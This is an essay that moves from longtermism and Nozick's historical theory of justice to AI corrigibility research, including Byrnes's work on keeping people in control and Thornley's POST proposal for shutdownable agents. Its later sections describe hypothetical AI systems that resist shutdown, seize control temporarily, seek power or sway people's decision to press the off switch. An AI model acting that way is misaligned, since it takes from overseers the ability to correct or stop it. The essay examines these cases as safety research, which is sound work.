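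Schwitzgebel begins with the possibility that the universe lasts for ever. Raising a hand moves some particles, which move others, and over infinite time the disturbance would have infinitely many good and bad effects. Infinite good plus infinite harm has no defined total, so even a 0.1 per cent chance that the universe is like this leaves the expected value of every action undefined. We can avoid this problem by ignoring effects after some very distant date because nobody can predict them, but he points out that the same ignorance might justify a much earlier cutoff.

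Schwitzgebel also thinks we cannot tell which actions would help. Suppose the Earth is worth X per year with people and other species, X/100 with only other species, and X/200 after people have ruined it. If people ruin it in 10,000 years and die out, the next billion years are worth about 5 million X. If humanity dies out peacefully now, they are worth 10 million X. He chose these numbers to show how easily someone can construct a calculation for almost any conclusion about the distant future, not to recommend extinction.

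Even an action that pushes in the right direction may have a negligible effect, because its influence has to survive a long series of uncertain events. If there is a 1 per cent chance each century that something cancels that influence, it has about 4 chances in 100,000 of lasting 100,000 years.

Thorstad takes a more moderate view in *The scope of longtermism*, arguing that most actions make no large and lasting difference, so the probability of an effect usually falls quickly as its size increases. He allows exceptions, such as the American programme that tracked about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. If it prevented extinction, the effect would last as long as humanity survived. On a low estimate of the future population, Thorstad puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life, but this seems to leave out the chance of an impact, which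 he gives as one every 6,000 centuries. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000, whereas he says charities can save a life today for several thousand dollars. On his highest estimate of the future population, the cost is a tiny fraction of a cent even with this correction.

MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. He also questions whether extinction is a special case. If humans died out, he thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks it about as likely as not that aliens would settle our part of space. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives here. Anyone who thinks preventing it is important must therefore make some judgement about which civilisations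 are better, and sceptics about the far future say nobody can make that kind of judgement.

However, a ball in a round bowl settles at the bottom wherever it starts, so the settling ball does not prove that early choices matter. The review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that MacAskill confuses an immortal power taking over and enforcing its own values with competition gradually selecting whichever values spread best. Both could end in permanent stability, but if competition always selects the same values, it makes little difference who was ahead at the start.

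In a forum discussion of MacAskill's essay *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a reader doubts that one culture could last across many star systems, because the speed of light would limit contact between them. This is a good objection to the idea that a single culture could survive. It is a weaker objection to the idea that shares of resources could last, because distance also makes territory harder to conquer.

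### Why so much depends on persistence

In the picture of history as a path through possible states, Shovelain and Kristoffersson include both good and bad regions that the world cannot leave once it enters. A small change of course now can decide which of these regions the world enters if it is about to enter one, but will make little difference to where it ends up if it will keep wandering for millions of years.

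Suppose a choice made today improves every century by one unit for as long as its effect lasts. With a 1 per cent chance of cancellation each century, the effect lasts about 100 centuries on average. If lock-in preserves it for a billion years, it lasts 10 million centuries. A one-in-100,000 chance of lock-in would therefore contribute as much expected value as the ordinary effect. Anyone who accepts such calculations and thinks lock-in is much more likely than that should judge today's choices mainly by what they might make permanent. Schwitzgebel does not accept such calculations and prefers to plan for the next several hundred years.

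The two views can also lead to opposite decisions. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, governments could form a strong world government that reduces the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also be more authoritarian, and would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. The expected value of the future is 99 per cent of what it could be without the world government and 95 per cent with it, so the governments should refuse. But if later generations restored their freedom, so that the loss lasted for less than a fifth of the future, and value is spread evenly over time, the future would lose less than 1 per cent of its total value. Forming the world government would then be the better choice.

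## Identical states with different histories

Someone holds a *history-sensitive value* if they think two identical present states can differ in worth because their pasts differ. Such values can lead to disagreements that even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle, like the one about a fortune gained by fraud. A good enough forecast would settle whether a world government would do lasting harm, because that question is about the future.

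### Two towns with the same holdings

The best-known defence of such a value concerns property. In *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) contrasts two ways of judging whether a distribution of goods is just. Under a *current time-slice principle*, justice depends only on who has what now, measured against a standard such as equality or the greatest total happiness. Under a *historical principle*, it also depends on how people came to have what they have.

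Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each own 10 gold coins, and Ben gives 5 of his to Anna. In a second town, three people just like them start with the same coins, but Anna takes 5 from Ben while he sleeps. In both towns everyone later forgets how the coins changed hands, and no record survives.

| | Town of gifts | Town of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Coins at the start (Anna, Ben, Carla) | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
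| Coins now | 15, 5, 10 | 15, 5, 10 |
| How 5 coins moved | Ben gave them | Anna took them |
| Just, if only equality now matters? | no | no |
| Just, on Nozick's theory? | yes | no |

Someone who uses a time-slice principle must give both towns the same verdict, whatever the standard. On Nozick's theory, people are entitled to what they fairly acquire when nobody owns it, and to what they receive by a legitimate transfer from someone entitled to it. A further principle covers correcting past injustices. If the starting point is just and every step is legitimate, the result is just, much as valid reasoning from true premises gives a true conclusion. But Nozick points out that a conclusion is true if somebody *could* derive it from true premises, while holdings are not just merely because they could have arisen fairly. In the second town Ben did not give Anna the coins, and the fact that he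 could have doesn't entitle her to them.

People can agree with Nozick that history matters without sharing his politics. He mentions prisoners, who have much less than other people. To decide whether that is unjust, most of us would want to know whether they committed a crime. He also mentions socialists who believe that workers are entitled to what they produce. These socialists would not be satisfied with a society that had the right pattern of rich and poor but gave the workers' share to the owners.

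History seems less decisive in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes rulers who seize a state built through years of murder and plunder, then have a change of heart and use its power only to protect people's rights. That state's legitimacy seems to depend mainly on how it behaves now. Nozick also leaves open how far back to go in correcting old injustices, which is a serious gap in a theory that makes present ownership depend on a chain of past transfers.

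### Wilt Chamberlain's quarter

Nozick's most famous argument is that nobody can preserve a favoured pattern of holdings without constantly interfering in people's lives. He asks readers to start with the distribution they like best, which might be equality, with $1,000 for everyone. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket to his home games, and in one season a million people gladly pay. Counting only these payments, each fan now has $999.75 and Chamberlain has $251,000.

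The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend some of it to watch Chamberlain play. People who stayed at home still have their $1,000. If the first distribution was just and people moved from it voluntarily, Nozick asks, how can the second be unjust? To restore equality, a government would have to stop the fans from paying Chamberlain or take the money from him afterwards.

G. A. Cohen's *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (2009) gives a leading reply. Fans who value equality may not want anyone to become so rich, but each knows that staying away alone would change nothing. They might therefore vote for a tax that limits differences in wealth, and then buy tickets without worrying about the result. Cohen also argues that the people at home are affected, because great wealth gives its owner power over others.

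The point about voting does not fully answer Nozick, who doubts that everyone would want to preserve the pattern. A tax would still take money from those who disagreed. The point about power is stronger, but it is a prediction. Someone who worried about Chamberlain's future power would worry just as much if he had found the money in a field, so this part of the dispute does not depend on the past. The remaining disagreement is about ownership. Nozick assumes that a just share includes the right to pass all of it on untaxed. A defender of equality can say that everyone's $1,000 was subject to tax from the beginning.

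Rejecting time-slice principles does not commit anyone to Nozick's own theory. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, argues that time-slice principles have a major problem, but that not all patterned principles are time-slice principles. Rewarding people in proportion to their moral merit, for instance, creates a pattern that depends on what they have done. Anyone who judges paths also has to say which steps are legitimate, and Nozick says little about this. In Cohen's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rolling pin accidentally rolls downhill into a neighbour's kitchen, and the neighbour mistakes it for one he had lost. The rolling pin still isn't his, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

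### Suffering that nobody remembers

The path can also matter to someone who has no view about property. Suppose two patients have the same operation. The first sleeps through it. The second wakes up, cannot move or speak, and is in agony for an hour, after which a drug erases every memory of it. The next morning both are in the same condition and have the same life ahead of them, but the second has been through something worse.

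| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Hour before the operation | 1 | 1 |
| Hour of the operation | 0 | −50 |
| An hour the next morning | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | −48 |

In the morning, the patients are in the same condition and have identical futures, so neither their present state nor a forecast made then distinguishes them. A forecast made the evening before does distinguish them, because one patient's agony is still to come. A surgeon choosing between a reliable anaesthetic and an unreliable one followed by the memory drug can therefore make the right choice by forecasting, as long as the forecast counts every hour and not only the last.

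The two towns have the same holdings on each day, so counting every day does not distinguish them. Nozick notes that judging a whole series of distributions is no more historical than judging one. The towns differ only in the act that led from one distribution to the next. An evaluator could give the theft itself a bad score, just as it could the hour of agony, and would then have a reason to prevent the theft.

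The two cases differ, however, in whether the past affects what people should do now. The agony lowers the second patient's total by the same amount whatever happens next. If one treatment would add 10 points to the rest of a patient's life and another 7, the first is 3 points better for either patient. But on Nozick's view, the theft changes what Anna ought to do now, because she owes Ben 5 coins in one town and nothing in the other, even though someone looking only at the future would find the same options and results in both.

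The defence of judging complete states doesn't settle this disagreement, because that defence concerns what the past can add to a prediction, and the predictions for the two towns are already identical.

If the laws of physics are reversible, so that the present determines the past as well as the future, then towns with different pasts can never be exactly alike. They will differ at least in the movements of their air molecules. But nobody cares about those molecules for their own sake, so they would matter to a judgement of the towns only as traces of a theft.

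### Writing the past into the state

A mathematician can remove the apparent conflict between judging states and judging paths by adding the past to the description of the state:

extended state = (present state, record of all earlier states and actions)

Each path up to time T now corresponds to exactly one extended state at T. For any score U that someone gives to paths, there is therefore a score W for extended states such that

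W(extended state at T) = U(path up to T)

The record can often be short. For the patients, a running total of their hourly scores is enough. For the towns, it could be a ledger of every transfer and whether the owner agreed to it. The number of possible full records, however, grows very quickly with time. If the world could be in any of 10 states each day, there would be 10³⁰ possible paths over thirty days.

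The translation also works in reverse, since someone who judges only the final state is judging paths by their endpoints. Whether a person judges "states" or "paths" is therefore partly a matter of notation.

Two extended states can have the same complete present but different records. Everything that follows will then be the same, apart from the records. Anyone who ranks one state above the other must therefore care about the past itself. The translation lets a theory of states represent this concern, but it is not a reason to give the concern up.

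The record in the formula is accurate by definition, but people can alter a record in the world. If a town rewarded Anna for a clean ledger, she could either stop stealing or change the entries.

Allowing preferences to depend on whole histories has a drawback, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. He discusses an example in which a restaurant customer repeatedly pays a cent to switch between a pineapple pizza and a mushroom one. After 100 exchanges she has the pizza she started with and a dollar less. If she cares only about what she ends up with, she has wasted her money. But if she enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, she has paid for something she wanted. Byrnes credits the researcher Rohin Shah with the point that any behaviour at all is ideal for *some* preferences over histories. We therefore can't predict what someone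 will do if we know only that they have such preferences.

### Ending up in control or staying in control

Byrnes applies the distinction to the goals of AI systems. *Preferences about future states* concern only how the world is after a course of action ends, especially long after. Other preferences may depend on anything, including what happens along the way. He wants an AI to be *corrigible*. A corrigible AI lets people switch it off or change its goals, and it repairs its off switch if the switch breaks, but it doesn't press the switch itself or persuade people to press it.

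Suppose an AI compares two plans for the next fifty years. Under the first, people are in control the whole time. Under the second, the AI takes control in year 1 and gives it back in year 49. If the AI's goal is for people to *end up* in control, it has no reason to prefer the first plan, but it does if the goal is for people to *remain* in control. Byrnes argues that being able to switch an AI off when we want to is a goal of the second kind, and that it can't be expressed as a ranking of distant future states.

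Byrnes suggests an AI that scores each plan both on its results and on how well it fits the idea that people remain in control. If the first plan is worth 60 points for its results and the second 100, the AI chooses the first as long as control is worth more than 40 points. If the AI simply adds the scores, however, good enough results can outweigh the loss of control. If control were worth 50 points, a plan that took it away but scored 10,000 for its results would win. Byrnes leaves room for a more complicated way of combining the scores. He also says that how an AI would learn the idea of control, and what it should do in strange situations where the idea breaks down, are open problems.

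Part of the difficulty comes from judging only the final state. The viability kernel requires *every* later state to be acceptable. If an evaluator counts a state as acceptable only when people are in control, the second plan fails in year 1. Evaluating the whole future catches this failure, as it does the erased agony, while a check of the final state would miss both.

One reader objected that preferences over paths are still consequentialist, since a path is just a longer description of the consequences. The reader added that, according to work by Alex Turner, such preferences would lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. This could happen because staying on can add many more paths than final states. Suppose an AI can shut down now or stay on for ten days, with two options each day. Staying on allows 1,024 paths, which we can assume lead to only ten final states. If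 the AI's favourite final state is equally likely to be any of these ten or the state of being off, it prefers shutdown with a probability of 1 in 11. If its favourite path is equally likely to be any of the 1,025, including immediate shutdown, the probability is less than 1 in 1,000.

This count assumes that the AI gets its preferences at random. David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises a similar assumption in a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad argues that trained systems generalise, so one that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes will probably not steal a rare albino snake either. The objection based on this count is therefore a good reason not to give an AI arbitrary preferences over paths, but it is weaker against the particular preference that Byrnes proposes.

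The same reader objected more specifically that control depends on what *would* happen if people tried to use the switch. Byrnes offered a ranking in which the best outcome is that nobody presses the switch, the next best is that somebody presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is that somebody presses it and the AI stays on. The reader answered that this ranking gives the AI a reason to influence whether people press the switch, when people want their own decision to determine the result.

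A complete description of the present can settle part of this, because an engineer can examine the wiring and work out what pressing the switch would do. But whether people decided freely depends on how they reached their decision, as it does for Ben. If Anna had lied to Ben to get the coins, they would not be a true gift, even though he handed them over himself.

Another reader pointed out that an earlier corrigibility method already used preferences that were not only about future states, and Byrnes added a correction. That method gave the AI no reason to repair a broken switch, so letting preferences depend on the path is not enough to solve the problem.

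### Preferences only between lives of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) makes the more exact proposal that an AI should have Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories, or POST. Thornley treats each path, or trajectory, as a possible life of the AI, whose length is the number of steps before shutdown. The AI may prefer one ten-step life to another, but must have no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step life, however good either is. Thornley defines "no preference" by behaviour, so an AI with no preference between two options chooses between them at random.

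In his example, an AI that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it.

| | Allows shutdown | Resists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown after one step | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if that happens | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it lasts two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown. Thornley's AI compares the options separately for a short life and for a long one. Allowing shutdown scores higher in both cases, by 1 to 0 if the life is short and by 3 to 2 if it is long, so the AI allows it.

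Thornley proves a general version of this result. He assumes that the AI will not give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. He compares this to someone who spins a wheel for a free ice cream and won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel, because they have no preference among the flavours. He also assumes that the AI never takes an option when it prefers another available option, and that it satisfies three further conditions he expects of any competent agent. These extend POST from single lives to gambles over lives. It follows that the AI never resists shutdown when some way of allowing it would be better for at least one length of life and no worse for any other. The proof works even if the AI has bad goals, because it puts almost no limits on what the AI wants among lives of the same length.

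Whether resisting leaves the AI worse off in this sense depends on the situation. Suppose that surviving after resistance would be evidence that the AI is powerful, so that it expects 10 paperclips instead of 2 from a long life. Allowing shutdown is still better if the life is short, but resisting is better if it is long, so the proof no longer applies. Thornley also derives a stronger rule, under which the AI adds up the value at each length and ignores how likely each length is. If every paperclip counts equally, resisting scores 10 under this rule and allowing shutdown scores 4. Thornley expects such cases to be rare and the resistance to be weak, since surviving with hardly any effort would be even better evidence of power. In his example, resisting this way raises the chance of a longer life from 10 to only 10.01 per cent.

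Thorstad mainly objects that POST makes an AI less useful. A game might end after two steps unless the AI presses a button that adds three more. If the short game yields one coin and the long game two, an ordinary agent presses the button and gets two, while an AI that chooses each length half the time averages 1.5. If the long game yields 100 coins, that AI averages only 50.5. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds and found them nearly as useful as possible. But they measured usefulness relative to the best result for each length, so they did not count the coins lost by choosing a short game.

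He compares the AI to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying taxes whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses similar cases and answers that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers to stay out of jail. His AI has no preference between a long life and a short one. This defends the AI's consistency well, but its owner may well prefer the longer life and the extra coins.

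POST also makes the AI's choices depend on its past. Thornley illustrates this kind of preference with a person who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. This person might trade mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with a flavor they like less than the one they started with. They can avoid this by sticking to a plan. Someone who gave up mint with chips will then refuse to trade the pistachio for plain mint, while someone who started with pistachio may accept, although both have the same ice cream and get the same offer. Some philosophers think it is irrational for a preference to depend on the past in this way. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs to know whether an AI can behave like this, and it can if it remembers its plan.
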